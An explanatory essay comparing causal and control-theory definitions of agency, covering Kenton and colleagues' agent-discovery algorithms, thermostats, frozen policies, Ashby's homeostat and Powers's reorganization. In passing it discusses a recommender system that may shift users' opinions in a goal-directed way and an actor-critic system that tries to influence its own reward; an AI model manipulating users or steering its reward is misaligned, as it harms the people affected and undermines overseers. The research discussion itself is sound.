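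A terminal edge shows that the mouse cares about the cheese, but not whether it wants to get the cheese or avoid it. A mouse that hated cheese would go left when the cheese was usually on the right, and right when the cheese was usually on the left, so its policy would depend on the cheese just as much as that of a mouse that wanted it. To tell the two mice apart, the experimenter has to look at which way the policy changed.

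The second condition excludes mechanisms that respond to others for reasons unrelated to their own effects. Suppose a website recommends the articles that a model of its users predicts will get the most clicks, and that developers fitted the model to past users' clicks. If people reacted differently to what they read, the developers would get a different model. But this would happen even if nobody used the model's predictions, so the arrow from people's reactions to the model is not a terminal edge.

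This arrow still matters for safety. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed using predicted clicks as the utility for such a system, so that it would have no incentive to shift people's opinions. A graph without mechanisms seemed to support this. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, added the mechanisms and found a path from people's reactions, through the model, to the recommendation policy, so the system could be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. They add that the 2021 proposal was probably meant for predictions obtained by a different procedure, but the original graph did not show how the predictions were obtained.

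### From experiments to agents

Economists and AI researchers often draw *game graphs*, in which they label some variables as decisions and others as utilities, and mark which agent each belongs to. The modeller usually assumes these labels, but Kenton and colleagues use two algorithms to derive them from experiments.

Algorithm 1 finds the arrows. For each pair of variables, the experimenter fixes all the others, changes the first, and checks whether the second changes. For instance, she holds *p* at 0.75, moves *q* from 0.9 to 0.1, and finds that the mouse's policy switches from right to left, so she draws an arrow from *q* to the policy. Making the mouse always go left doesn't change where the cheese usually is, so she draws no arrow back. She then checks that each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism, and applies the two conditions for terminal edges to every arrow between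 mechanisms.

Algorithm 2 labels a variable a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leads out of its mechanism. It labels every other variable a chance variable. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal edges, directly or through other decisions and utilities, belong to the same agent. The mouse's graph has one terminal edge, from the mechanism for the cheese to the policy, which is the mechanism for the direction. The direction is therefore a decision, the cheese is a utility, the position is a chance variable, and there is one agent.

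The algorithms can also correct a mistaken graph. In reinforcement learning, an *actor-critic* system has a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor that picks the action. One seemingly reasonable graph of such a system shows only the critic as an agent. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that this graph implies the system isn't trying to influence its reward, although in practice it clearly is.

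Kenton and colleagues model the actor as maximising the critic's prediction, and the critic as minimising the squared error of that prediction. If an experimenter changes how actions affect the world, the critic must change its predictions to stay accurate. If she holds the critic fixed, the actor does not respond to the change, because its utility depends only on the critic's prediction. The algorithms therefore identify both as agents, with different utilities, whereas Christiano's graph had left out the actor.

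A simpler graph without the critic shows the whole system as one agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues also accepted this graph but gave no argument for it, as Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) note in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. Jørgensen and colleagues argue for it using a formal account of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a more detailed one.

Running Algorithm 1 on a real system would be a lot of work. In an online discussion of the paper, Zachary Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs grows at that rate, but the experimenter may also have to test each pair at many settings of the other variables. Ten variables form 90 ordered pairs, and even if each variable has only two values, the other eight can be set in 256 ways. The experimenter can stop testing a pair as soon as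 she sees a response, but she has to try every setting to establish that there is no arrow. Whenever she changes a mechanism, she also has to wait for the agent to finish learning.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which proposes a rival measure, describes the algorithm as theoretical rather than practical. Everitt largely agreed in the online discussion of Kenton and colleagues' work. In his view, the experiment is valuable because someone could run it in principle, which gives arguments about agents something definite to refer to.

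### What the theorem guarantees

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, the two algorithms recover the correct game graph, including its arrows, labels and division into agents.

The most demanding assumption is that agents respond optimally. After any set of changes to the mechanisms, every agent must adopt the policy with the highest expected utility in every situation it might face, given what the other agents do. Agents must therefore learn of every change. Real animals and training runs don't fully meet this assumption, but the experiment can still work. If a mouse went right in 80% of episodes before the cheese moved and in 40% afterwards, the change in its behaviour would still reveal the arrow, although the theorem would not cover this case.

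Agents must also break ties consistently. When *p* is 0.5, the mouse has no reason to prefer either direction. If it happened to go right when the cheese was on the right and left when it was on the left, its policy would seem to respond to the cheese even though its choice made no difference. The arrow would then fail the second condition for a terminal edge, and the algorithms would fail to identify the agent.

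Jørgensen and colleagues use a different definition, under which a system is an agent with a given utility function if its policy is a rational response to that function however the other mechanisms are set. A related problem is that everything is an agent by this standard, since a constant utility function, like the all-zero reward function, fits any behaviour. They therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, which excludes the rock in the pipe.

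Another assumption is that the experimenter can make each variable follow any fixed rule. Kenton and colleagues use this in their proof to construct an experiment that detects any decision. In the mouse example, the experimenter removes the ice, so that *p* is 1, and puts the cheese on the right every time. She then puts it on the left every time. An optimal mouse switches from right to left. If she repeats the experiment but stops the mouse's direction from affecting where it ends up, the mouse has no reason to switch.

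Kenton and colleagues also assume that only decisions have terminal edges leading into their mechanisms. This makes the guarantee against false positives weaker than it sounds, because the proof that the algorithms won't mistake another variable for a decision relies on assuming that no other variable would pass the test.

The remaining assumption is that each agent's decisions and utilities form a single connected group. To form the groups, the modeller draws a line from each decision to every utility of the same agent that it affects, ignoring effects that pass through another of that agent's utilities. Each group must contain at least one decision and one utility, and it must include all of one agent's decisions and utilities and no one else's. Kenton and colleagues give two examples where this fails. In one, a human and a robot share the same utility, so the algorithms count them as one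 agent. In the other, one player's payoff depends only on what a second player does. She could still benefit by choosing a policy that the second player responds to, but the algorithms treat her choice as a chance variable and don't identify her as an agent.

Identifying a decision requires much weaker conditions than recovering the whole graph. The graph must include the utility or a variable on a path to it, and that variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its policy. The experimenter must also be able to make a change that alters the best policy and that the agent can respond to. Under these weaker conditions, however, the algorithms may also mislabel some variables as decisions.

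### What the modeller has to supply

The abstract of the 2022 paper presents an algorithm for discovering agents from data. The abstract of the 2023 journal version, reprinted in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), adds "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The modeller has to choose the variables, and that choice can affect which ones count as decisions and utilities. She also needs a clear procedure for measuring and setting each variable, including the mechanisms.

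She also has to decide which variables are mechanisms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* points out that one can draw the mouse's world with the same causal structure but without marking any variable as a mechanism. The algorithms then find no agent, although nothing about the mouse has changed. Ryan Carey, who worked with Hammond on mechanised graphs, raised a similar objection in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary of their paper. He wrote that one must know what counts as a policy before applying the definition to a physical system, and he doubted that questions such as whether a spinal reflex is a policy have objectively right answers.

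Everitt agreed that the method relies on this division, but replied that the bandit example shows how to obtain it. If a game repeats, the modeller can start from the object-level variables of each round and treat whatever governs them across rounds as the mechanisms. This is a good answer for the bandit and the mouse, where rounds have clear ends and learning happens only between them. Roman Leventov, another commenter, objected that people and other agents capable of reflection can change their policy for a whole class of decisions after a single event. If this happens during an episode, the boundaries between episodes no longer separate the policy from the actions it produces.

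*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also objects that the definition gives only a yes or a no. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how well a system adapts by comparing its performance with and without an intervention. If the cheese is moved from being mostly on the right to mostly on the left, a mouse that switches completely keeps its 70% chance of finding it, while a mouse that never switches drops to 30%. A mouse that learns to go left in 60% of episodes has a 54% chance. Kenton and colleagues' algorithms would draw the same arrow for this mouse as for the one that switches completely.

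The modeller also has to decide what to include in the system she is testing. A mouse does its own learning, but whether a thermostat or a frozen policy qualifies as an agent depends on whether she includes the process that created it.

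## Why do the two tests disagree about thermostats and frozen policies?

A working thermostat passes the test for the controlled variable, because it warms the room again after someone opens a window. Under the causal definition the same thermostat is not an agent, although the thermostat together with the people who designed it is. The tests also part over some other systems:

| System | Cancels disturbances during an episode? | Would adopt a different policy by itself? | Would have a different policy, counting whatever created it? |
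|---|---|---|---|
| Rock blocking a pipe | No | No | No, if it got there by accident |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Spinal reflex | Sometimes | Probably not | Yes |
| Frozen reinforcement-learning policy | Often | Generally not | Yes |
| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first column shows the result of applying the Perceptual Control Theory test to each system. The last two columns follow Kenton and colleagues, except for the reflex, which Tom Everitt discussed later in an online exchange about their paper.

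Some spinal reflexes counteract their trigger. When a muscle is stretched, for example, a reflex makes it contract, which partly restores its length. But a reflex that finishes before its effects can feed back would fail the test for feedback control.

A frozen policy can also cancel disturbances. The maze policy, for example, has an arrow in every square. If the experimenter moves the agent three squares off its route, the arrows there still lead to the exit. But if she swaps the controls for left and right, the agent follows the old arrows and ends up against a wall. A policy that replayed a memorised list of moves would fail even if she only moved the agent.

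### The heater that cools

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their verdict with the rewired heater, which cools the room when the thermostat switches it on. If it is 10 °C outside and the heater can change the temperature by at most 25 degrees, the room ends up at −15 °C with the heater running at full power.

The reading falls every time the unit runs, so the thermostat has the evidence it would need to adapt. But its rule uses only the latest reading, so it can't take account of what happened last time. Only its designers could have adapted the rule, for instance by making the unit switch on above 20 °C. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat with its creation process is an agent, but the thermostat alone is not.

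The adaptation test applies to reinforcement learning in the same way. Most trained policies would be different only if someone retrained them in a different environment, so the training process counts as an agent and the frozen policy generally doesn't. A human counts as an agent apart from the process that created her, because she can change her behavior when someone tells her that the switch now cools the room.

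Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider the creation process may seem inconvenient. But they think it reveals an important fact, that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

### Why cancelling a disturbance is not a change of policy

The verdict on the thermostat follows from where the causal definition looks for a response. Let *T*₁ be the thermostat's reading in the first minute and *H*₁ the heater's setting, and number the later minutes in the same way. Kenton and colleagues don't allow loops among object-level variables, so a modeller has to draw the feedback loop as a chain:

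*T*₁ → *H*₁ → *T*₂ → *H*₂ → *T*₃ → …

The thermostat's rule, π, sets the heater from the latest temperature reading, so *H* = π(*T*). If the experimenter opens a window just before the second minute, *T*₂ falls, *H*₂ rises and *T*₃ starts to recover. The whole response runs along arrows between object-level variables, and π stays the same.

To count as an agent, the system needs an arrow into π from another mechanism. The experimenter looks for one by permanently changing how *H* affects the next *T*, for example by rewiring the heater. If π does not change, she draws no arrow, and the algorithms do not label *H* a decision. Kenton and colleagues give a simple example of a system with no agents, in which *X* causes *Y*, *Y* causes *Z*, and no mechanism depends on any other. The thermostat on its own has this form, no matter how well it keeps the room warm.

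No response to an open window could change this verdict. An object-level intervention, by definition, comes after the system has adopted its policy, so even a very good response is produced by that existing policy.

It makes sense to exclude such responses, because nobody would call a doorbell an agent for ringing when someone presses the button. But Perceptual Control Theory also excludes the doorbell, because ringing doesn't cancel anything that the press disturbed. The causal definition doesn't distinguish a response that restores the temperature from one that merely follows from a push, and that difference is most of why a thermostat seems more like an agent than a doorbell does.

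### When the best rule stays the same

The causal definition can also miss an agent if the experimenter makes the wrong change. Suppose the experimenter changes a mechanism by making the climate permanently colder, and the system has plenty of time to learn about it. If the heater is strong enough, "on below 20 °C, off above" is still the best rule, so an ideal agent choosing between simple rules of this kind would keep it.

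Two design teams want to keep rooms at 20 °C. One builds fixed heaters with no sensor, and the other builds the smoothly varying thermostat with a loop gain of 50. If the temperature outside goes from a steady 10 °C to a steady 0 °C, the first team has to double the heater's output, from 10 degrees of warming to 20. The second team hardly has to change anything. The room always settles slightly below the thermostat's dial setting, so to keep it at exactly 20 °C, the team would have to raise the dial from 20.2 °C to 20.4 °C. With a gain of 500, the dial would move by only 0.02 degrees.

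An experimenter who compared designs from before and after the cold set in would therefore see a large change from the team with the cruder product and almost none from the team with the thermostat. The thermostat deals with the cold during each episode, so its designers have little to change, and the difference isn't evidence that the first team cared more about warm rooms.

The mouse on the ice shows the same thing if we let it see the cheese before it chooses. As long as it usually ends up on the side it chose, its best rule is to head for the cheese. If it has a 75% chance of ending up where it chose, it finds the cheese in 75% of episodes, wherever the cheese tends to be. If the experimenter changes how often the cheese is on the right from 90% to 10%, the mouse goes from choosing right in 90% of episodes to choosing it in 10%, but it still follows the same rule. The best rule changes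 only if she makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides to the side it didn't choose. It should then head away from the cheese.

So she also has to measure the mouse's policy correctly. Counting how often it goes left is enough if it can't see the cheese before choosing, but if it can, she needs to compare its choices across trials where the cheese is in the same place.

For their proofs, Kenton and colleagues use a general criterion that Daphne Koller and Brian Milch published in 2003. A variable's mechanism can matter to the agent's best policy only if learning about that mechanism could help predict the agent's utility for someone who already knows everything the agent observes and which action it takes. When the mouse can see the cheese, knowing where the cheese usually is adds nothing. The thermostat has no outdoor sensor, so knowing the climate adds a little information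 about how fast the room will lose heat, which is why the perfectionist adjusts the dial.

A system that senses more can handle more changes without a new policy. So to test whether its policy depends on its effects, the experimenter has to choose a change that the existing policy handles badly, such as rewiring the heater. Choosing that change requires a guess about what the system is for, much as the test for the controlled variable starts with a guess about what the system controls.

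### Does it matter how the behaviour came about?

The tests measure different things, so both results on the thermostat can be correct. The remaining dispute is over which test shows that a system has a purpose. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, offers an early argument for counting the thermostat as purposeful. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow studied how an object's output relates to its input and deliberately left out its internal structure.

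Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow did not think that every machine has a purpose. A clock runs in an orderly way, but not towards any final state. Someone can fire a gun at a target or at random, so the goal does not belong to the gun. They thought a target-seeking torpedo was different because its remaining distance from the target controls what it does next. They held that purposefulness in this sense is "quite independent of causality", which would make the torpedo's history irrelevant to whether its behaviour is purposeful. Perceptual Control Theory has kept much of this view. *The Things We Do*, a book in that tradition, has a section on the purposeful behaviour of a car's cruise control.

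Rosenblueth and colleagues' account has trouble with actions too fast to correct. They wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet their own classification includes purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake striking at a frog. Like the dart player, the snake probably can't correct its aim on the way, so a disturbance during the strike would reveal no goal. But if frogs started dodging to the left, snakes might come to aim further left, through learning or evolution, and that adaptation could count as evidence of agency under the causal definition.

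The philosopher Larry Wright argued for looking at why behaviour occurs. On his analysis, a system does *B* for the sake of a goal *G* if and only if:

- *B* tends to bring about *G*, and
- *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

The rock in the pipe meets the first condition but not the second, since blocking the flow isn't why it got stuck there. Whether the thermostat meets the second condition depends on how far back we look. It switches the heater on because the reading is low, and would do so even if the heater cooled the room. But it has that rule because its designers knew that the rule keeps rooms warm. The causal definition resembles an experimental test of Wright's second condition. If a system does *B* because *B* leads to *G*, then breaking the link between *B* and *G* should eventually change what the system does.

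*Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior* objects that human action doesn't fit the second condition. This seems right for mistaken beliefs. Someone may press a lift button to close the doors when the button has been dead for years. Pressing it has no tendency to close them, so she must be pressing it because she believes it does. The causal definition fits this case better because it allows her time to learn. If the button works in one building and not in another, she will eventually press it only where it works.

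The critique also raises the problem of reverse causation, since Wright's wording can suggest that a result causes the behaviour that produced it. Repeated trials resolve this problem in cases like the lift, where the results of earlier presses affect later ones. They help less with an action that someone performs once, which has to be explained by what she already believes.

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished the event that triggers a behaviour from whatever set the system up to respond that way. A drop in temperature triggers the heater, but the electrician's wiring explains why the drop turns on the heater rather than ringing a bell. Dretske held that purposeful action requires thought that controls the behaviour. The thermostat's sensor does control the heater, but only because the electrician understood what the sensor measures. An animal that learns doesn't need anyone else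 to make this connection. A bird that gets sick after eating a poisonous butterfly will avoid similar butterflies because its own experience has connected what it sees to what it does.

By this standard, a frozen policy has a better claim to agency than a thermostat. Its developers chose the reward and the training algorithm, but the policy's own successes and failures in training shaped its weights. The causal definition groups it with the thermostat, because neither can change its rule now. The two tests disagree because a frozen policy learned its rule but can no longer learn another.

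Copies are a problem for any account of agency that relies on a system's history. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained maze policy. The two policies would make the same move in every square and recover from the same disturbances, but only one would have learned anything. Someone who knew the weights could predict both equally well without knowing where either came from.

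But history does explain why the trained policy is good at mazes, while the random policy's skill is an enormous coincidence. It also helps predict what the same training would have produced in a different maze. The causal definition, when it includes the creation process, concerns this second kind of prediction.

### Inherited agency and "proper agents"

Ryan Carey questioned what counts as a policy, and in the same comment he asked Kenton and colleagues what counts as having a reason. He asked whether an ant's decision to fight comes from some representation of a desire to save its queen and, if so, how accurate the ant's belief about the coming battle has to be.

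Everitt answered both questions by looking at where the behaviour came from. A spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so he said it reflects "an agentic decision by evolution". He compared this to the thermostat, which inherits its agency from its designers, and said the same of the ant. He contrasted such systems with "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably wouldn't quite. Everitt described his thoughts on this as half-developed.

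Inherited agency explains why the thermostat is a hard case. Its designers adapted it to keep rooms warm, but it didn't do any of the adapting itself. However, almost anything can inherit agency. Suppose a plumber picks a rock out of a heap because it is the right size to block a pipe, and would have picked a bigger one if the pipe had been wider. The rock inherits agency from the plumber just as the thermostat does from its designers, so inherited agency doesn't distinguish the two. A disturbance does, because the thermostat responds when the room gets colder, while the rock does nothing when the water pressure rises.

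"Proper" agency is more informative, though it probably can't apply to everything a system does. A person who learns that her car's steering is reversed will learn to steer the other way, but telling her that a stretch reflex is harming her won't stop the reflex. So she would be a proper agent for some of what her body does, and the rest would be inherited from evolution. This isn't a serious problem for the causal definition, which labels particular variables as decisions, but asking whether a whole system is a proper agent is often too coarse.

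Roman Leventov, in a reply to Kenton and colleagues, objected to calling the combined system an agent. He wrote that most people think of agents as physical things, and that a thermostat with its creation process is a strange thing that would include the designers' meetings, which may have ended decades ago. He suggested another word, such as "consequentialist", for whatever meets the definition.

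This complaint is partly about words, but the words matter to someone deciding what to do about a frozen policy, because they can switch off the policy but not the training run that made it, which has already finished. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) uses "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system with a certain internal architecture. This distinction lets us say that the thermostat is the product of a goal-directed process without calling either the thermostat or its history an agent.

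Later work by some of the same researchers treats a thermostat as partly agentic. MacDermott and colleagues describe agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including how many options a system has and how quickly and effectively it adapts. They rank a human as more agentic than a fish, and a fish as more agentic than a thermostat.

By contrast, *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) excludes the thermostat. It builds on the causal definition and requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. The thermostat fails the last two requirements. A robotic gripper that updates its grasp policy after successes and failures meets all three, as does a self-driving car that adapts its driving to the conditions.

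The car is a less clear case than the gripper, because a car that brakes earlier on a wet road may be following a fixed rule that takes wetness as an input, just as a thermostat runs the heater for longer on a cold day. If so, the car differs from the thermostat mainly in having a model of how steering and braking affect its position and speed. An experimenter would have to look inside the car to find that model, or change the brakes and see whether the car's behaviour still made sense.

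### Judging a system by the best description of it

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, tried to settle the matter from behaviour alone. We can describe a system as a device, by stating which outputs follow which inputs, or as an agent, by naming a goal and assuming that the system pursues it fairly well. They give the two kinds of description equal odds to begin with and then apply Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities on evidence. If the agent descriptions together gave the observed behaviour a probability of *A*, and the device descriptions gave it *D*, then the probability that the system is an agent is

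*A*/(*A* + *D*)

In the most general version of their method, a description that takes *n* bits to write down starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so making it one bit shorter doubles its weight. Suppose one device description and one agent description both predict a system's behaviour perfectly, and no other description does nearly as well. If they are equally long, the system has a 50% chance of being an agent. If naming the goal makes the agent description one bit shorter, the chance is 67%, and with a ten-bit saving, it is 99.9%.

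A falling stone counts as a device. We could say that it wants to reach the ground, but that wouldn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly. The thermostat is on the "knife edge". "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting", so its behaviour gives little reason to prefer either description.

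Their third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The network can choose moves without searching ahead, and Orseau and colleagues call it entirely reactive. Describing it as a device requires a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas the description "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. They therefore think the network strongly invites description as an agent. Under the causal definition, however, a frozen network of this kind generally isn't one.

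The short description, "It wants to win at Go", is useful because it lets someone who knows Go but has never seen the weights predict that the network will defend a threatened group of stones. But if the organisers of a match announced that the player with the lower score would now win, a human player would start trying to lose territory, while the frozen network would play as before because nothing in the board position reflects the new rule. The description is good only if we add that "winning" means winning under the rules the network trained on, and we learn that we need to add this by changing the rules.

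The method also depends on how one weighs the descriptions. A long enough computer program can contain a general procedure for pursuing goals, and that program is a device description. If running time doesn't matter, describing an agent as a device therefore takes at most a fixed number of bits more than describing it as an agent.

Orseau and colleagues consider penalising programs that take a long time to run. But then nearly everything may look like an agent, because the time spent planning isn't counted for agent descriptions, so they suggest an extra penalty for goals. They call their definition relative and acknowledge that its verdicts depend on the observer. The thermostat is a close case, so a small change in the penalties could decide its verdict.

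### Where the system begins and ends

Kenton and colleagues accept that their verdicts depend on the modeller's choices, and illustrate this with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds the thermometer from it, and the thermometer's reading is either correct or not. Three modellers include different parts of this sequence in their models.

The first modeller includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether the reading is correct. The designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on a different scale or if the factory read blueprints differently, so the algorithms label the blueprint a decision and a correct reading the utility. The second modeller leaves out the blueprint. She finds that a different scale would have led to a different thermometer, so in her model the thermometer is the decision. The third leaves out whether the reading is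 correct and finds a designer whose utility is the thermometer.

These results are consistent because the two models define the thermometer's mechanism differently. In the first model, it is the way the factory turns blueprints into thermometers, which doesn't depend on the scale. In the second, it is whatever determines which thermometers exist, including the designer.

The causal test oddly classifies an ordinary thermometer as a decision when its designer is included. A thermometer has no effect on the temperature of the room, so it would fail any test for control, including the disturbance test. A thermostat considered without its designers passes the disturbance test but fails the causal one.

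Abel and colleagues argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices like these. To decide whether a system has agency, an observer must settle:

- where the system ends and its surroundings begin;
- which causal variables to use in deciding whether the system is the source of its own actions;
- what makes a goal meaningful rather than trivial;
- which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

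They call these four commitments together a reference frame. For the boundary, they cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of her or part of the world depending on how she uses it. For adaptation, they quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so what matters is what it adapts to.

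Much of the disagreement over the thermostat comes from where people draw the system's boundary and what they count as adaptation. If the system is only the box on the wall, someone who counts any corrective output as adaptation will say it adapts, while someone who counts only a change of rule will say it doesn't. The second person will say the system adapts if it also includes the designers, who can change the rule.

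Abel and colleagues go further and call the choice of frame arbitrary, which doesn't follow. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but a passenger who wants to know when her train will arrive has a good reason to measure the train's speed relative to the track. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that how well it helps us predict or explain might be a guide. They present their argument as philosophical and leave a formal definition and proof to future work.

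The choice of frame also doesn't change what happens in the experiments. The room warms up again after someone opens the window and freezes after someone rewires the heater, whether or not we call the thermostat an agent. A person who needs to know whether the pipes will burst can use both facts without settling that question.

The choice of frame is harder to ignore for a system that learns while it runs. A thermostat could switch its unit on for one minute every hour and record whether the reading rises or falls. If the reading rises, the thermostat would spend the rest of the hour running the unit when the room is below 20 °C. If the reading falls, it would run the unit when the room is above 20 °C. This thermostat would stop chilling the room within an hour of the rewiring.

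If the thermostat's policy maps only the latest reading to a heater setting, the thermostat has just adopted a new policy without its designers' help. If the policy maps the whole record of readings to a heater setting, the thermostat has followed the same policy all along, and its designers would have had no reason to build it differently had they known about the rewiring. The causal definition doesn't settle whether this thermostat is an agent until the modeller decides what its policy takes as input.

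## Is learning a slower kind of feedback control?

A thermostat that checks its own wiring every hour has a fast feedback loop that corrects the temperature and a slow one that corrects the fast loop's rule. We can test the fast loop by opening a window and the slow one by rewiring the heater.

If all learning worked like this, the test for the controlled variable and the retraining test would be the same test applied to loops of different speeds. Rewiring the heater would disturb the slow loop, and the new policy would be the action that cancels the disturbance. Researchers in both traditions have moved towards this view, and the basic idea is older than both traditions.

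### Ashby's homeostat

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine on this principle in the late 1940s. He held that an organism survives only while certain *essential variables*, such as its body temperature, stay within limits. Fast feedback normally keeps them there. If a variable crosses its limit, a second loop keeps changing the settings of the fast loop until the variable stays within limits again. Ashby called such a system *ultrastable*.

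In a lecture, Di Paolo (2006) explains Ashby's view that many organisms face both frequent small pushes to their main variables and occasional lasting changes to the parameters that govern those variables. In causal terms, the pushes are object-level interventions and the lasting changes are mechanism interventions.

Ashby's machine, the *homeostat*, had four units, each with a magnet that could swing to either side. The position of each magnet determined the electric currents that pushed the others. If a magnet swung too far from the centre, a switch in its unit moved to another of 25 positions, which arbitrarily changed the strength and direction of the incoming currents. The four switches had 390,625 possible combinations, and they kept stepping until the machine reached one in which the magnets returned to the centre after a push.

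When Ashby reversed a connection by hand, the magnets drove one another away from the centre. The switches then started stepping again until they reached a combination that worked with the reversed connection, although nothing in the machine represented which connection he had reversed.

An ultrastable thermostat could work the same way. Suppose its unit can both heat and cool, and someone crosses the wires so that a command to heat cools the room. When the temperature leaves the range from 15 to 25 °C, the thermostat picks a direction for its commands at random, waits, and picks again if the room has not recovered. Each pick has an even chance of being right, so it needs two picks on average.

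Blind search is very slow when many settings have to be right at once. With 20 two-way switches and only one good combination, it takes about a million tries on average, or 12 days at one per second. If each switch had its own essential variable, the machine could set the switches one at a time in about 40 seconds. Ashby's *multistable* systems, made of many ultrastable parts, can take advantage of this.

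### Reorganization and the swimming bacterium

Powers proposed a similar process, *reorganization*, to explain how an infant acquires her control systems. In *E-coli reorganization principle* (Powers, 2003), he reasoned that reorganization must work from the beginning of life, so it can't depend on skills or knowledge that come later. He suggested that a simple inherited system monitors critical variables in the body and, when they depart from their genetically fixed reference levels, randomly changes the brain's control systems, for example by altering the strength of connections between nerve cells. The changes stop when the resulting behaviour happens to bring the variables back to those levels, and start again if the variables depart from them.

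Powers contrasted this with reinforcement, in which a reward makes the behaviour that produced it more likely. In his account, the changes begin when there is an error and stop when it ends. He argued that this explains why a hungry animal can learn from being given food but not water.

He admitted that random changes seem a hopeless way to learn, and answered with the example of the bacterium *E. coli*. It can't steer, so it swims in a straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. As it swims, it senses changes in the concentration of a nutrient, and it delays the next tumble if the concentration is rising or tumbles sooner if it is falling.

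Suppose a bacterium can swim only left or right, at one unit per second. It tumbles after three seconds if the nutrient concentration is rising and after one second if it is falling. On average, two runs take it three units towards the nutrient and one unit away, a gain of two units in four seconds. It would approach the nutrient twice as fast if it could steer.

Marken and Powers presented this kind of movement as a control process in a 1989 paper, "Random-walk chemotaxis", which Marken reprints in *Mind Readings*. Powers's later computer demonstration lets a person play the bacterium. A dot moves across the screen in a straight line, and pressing the space bar sends it in a new random direction. According to Powers, people always reach the target, and on average they get there at least half as fast as they would if they could head straight for it.

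Whether this process counts as control or learning depends on what it changes. When a bacterium swims, its tumbling rule changes its position but the rule stays the same, so the swimming is the behaviour of a fixed policy. In reorganization, the same rule changes the settings of a control system, and so changes that system's policy. This is a strong argument for treating the two tests as one, because a single mechanism could pass either test.

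The method works well only if small changes to the settings affect the error. Suppose the thermostat with crossed wires has a loop gain of 50 and the same power limit and weather as the rewired heater. It too cools the room to −15 °C. A gain of −50 would bring the room back to 19.80 °C, but at any gain above about 0.71 the unit keeps cooling at full power. The temperature therefore stays the same as the gain drifts down from 50 to about 0.71, and can't be used to tell whether the gain is moving in the right direction. Ashby's homeostat would not have this problem, because its settings jump.

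The search also slows as the number of settings grows, as Powers found when using the method to solve equations with as many as 50 variables. According to *Characterising the learning process in the Vector representation*, this happens because almost every direction in a space with very many dimensions is nearly at right angles to the direction of the target. With *n* settings, a random step typically carries the system only 1/√*n* of its length towards the target, which is 14% for 50 settings and 0.1% for a million.

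### Reversing the mouse during a run

Marken and Powers also studied people adapting within a single run. In a 1989 experiment described in *More Mind Readings* (Marken, 2001), people used a mouse to keep a cursor aligned with a moving target. At intervals, the computer reversed the effect of the mouse, so that the same movement sent the cursor left instead of right. The cursor didn't jump when this happened, so nothing on the screen marked the reversal.

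A simulated control system with a single loop did the same task. After a reversal, both the person and the simulation corrected errors in the wrong direction. This made the errors larger, which led to faster movements in the same direction. About half a second after the reversal, the person abruptly changed and brought the cursor back. The simulation couldn't change, so its error grew until it ran off the graph.

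The error grows so quickly because the loop now amplifies it. Suppose the person corrects an error *x* at a speed of *kx*. The error shrinks as e^(−*kt*) before the reversal and grows as e^(*kt*) after it, where *t* is the time in seconds. If *k* is 6 per second, an error of 1 mm becomes 20 mm in half a second. With the mouse working normally, it would have shrunk to 0.05 mm.

Powers discussed the experiment in a 1995 comment on *Models and their worlds* (Bourbon and Powers, 1993) and put the runaway at about 0.4 seconds. In that earlier work, a one-loop model had correctly predicted what people would do when the target began to move irregularly and when a random disturbance pushed the cursor. The model failed at the reversal, which, unlike those changes, required a new rule. Powers and Marken then added a higher loop that reversed the lower loop's corrections when it detected a runaway,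 and the model worked again.

The failure is good evidence that people have something the one-loop model lacks. The repaired model's success is weaker evidence about what that is, because Marken and Powers designed the repair to fix this failure. They have also described the higher loop in different ways. In Powers's model it detects the runaway, while Marken writes that it controls the relationship between mouse and cursor movements. *Levels of Control*, an online version of the task, describes a "quality control" system that monitors how well the person is keeping the cursor on target.

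A half-second delay fits all of these descriptions. To choose between them, an experimenter could leave the mouse working normally and push the cursor away faster than the person can correct it. A loop that monitored only the quality of control would then reverse her corrections by mistake, while one that monitored the relationship between mouse and cursor would not.

In causal terms, the reversal is a mechanism intervention because it changes how the cursor depends on the mouse from then on. Kenton and colleagues would make such a change in every episode and wait for learning to converge. Marken and Powers made it in the middle of an episode, when the person had already adopted a policy but could still change it. A single run can therefore show her both cancelling disturbances and adapting to a new mechanism.

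The person can adapt to the change only if it lasts long enough. If the computer switched the mouse back after 0.2 seconds, the reversal would be just another disturbance to the person, and the experimenter would see only the fast loop making things worse.

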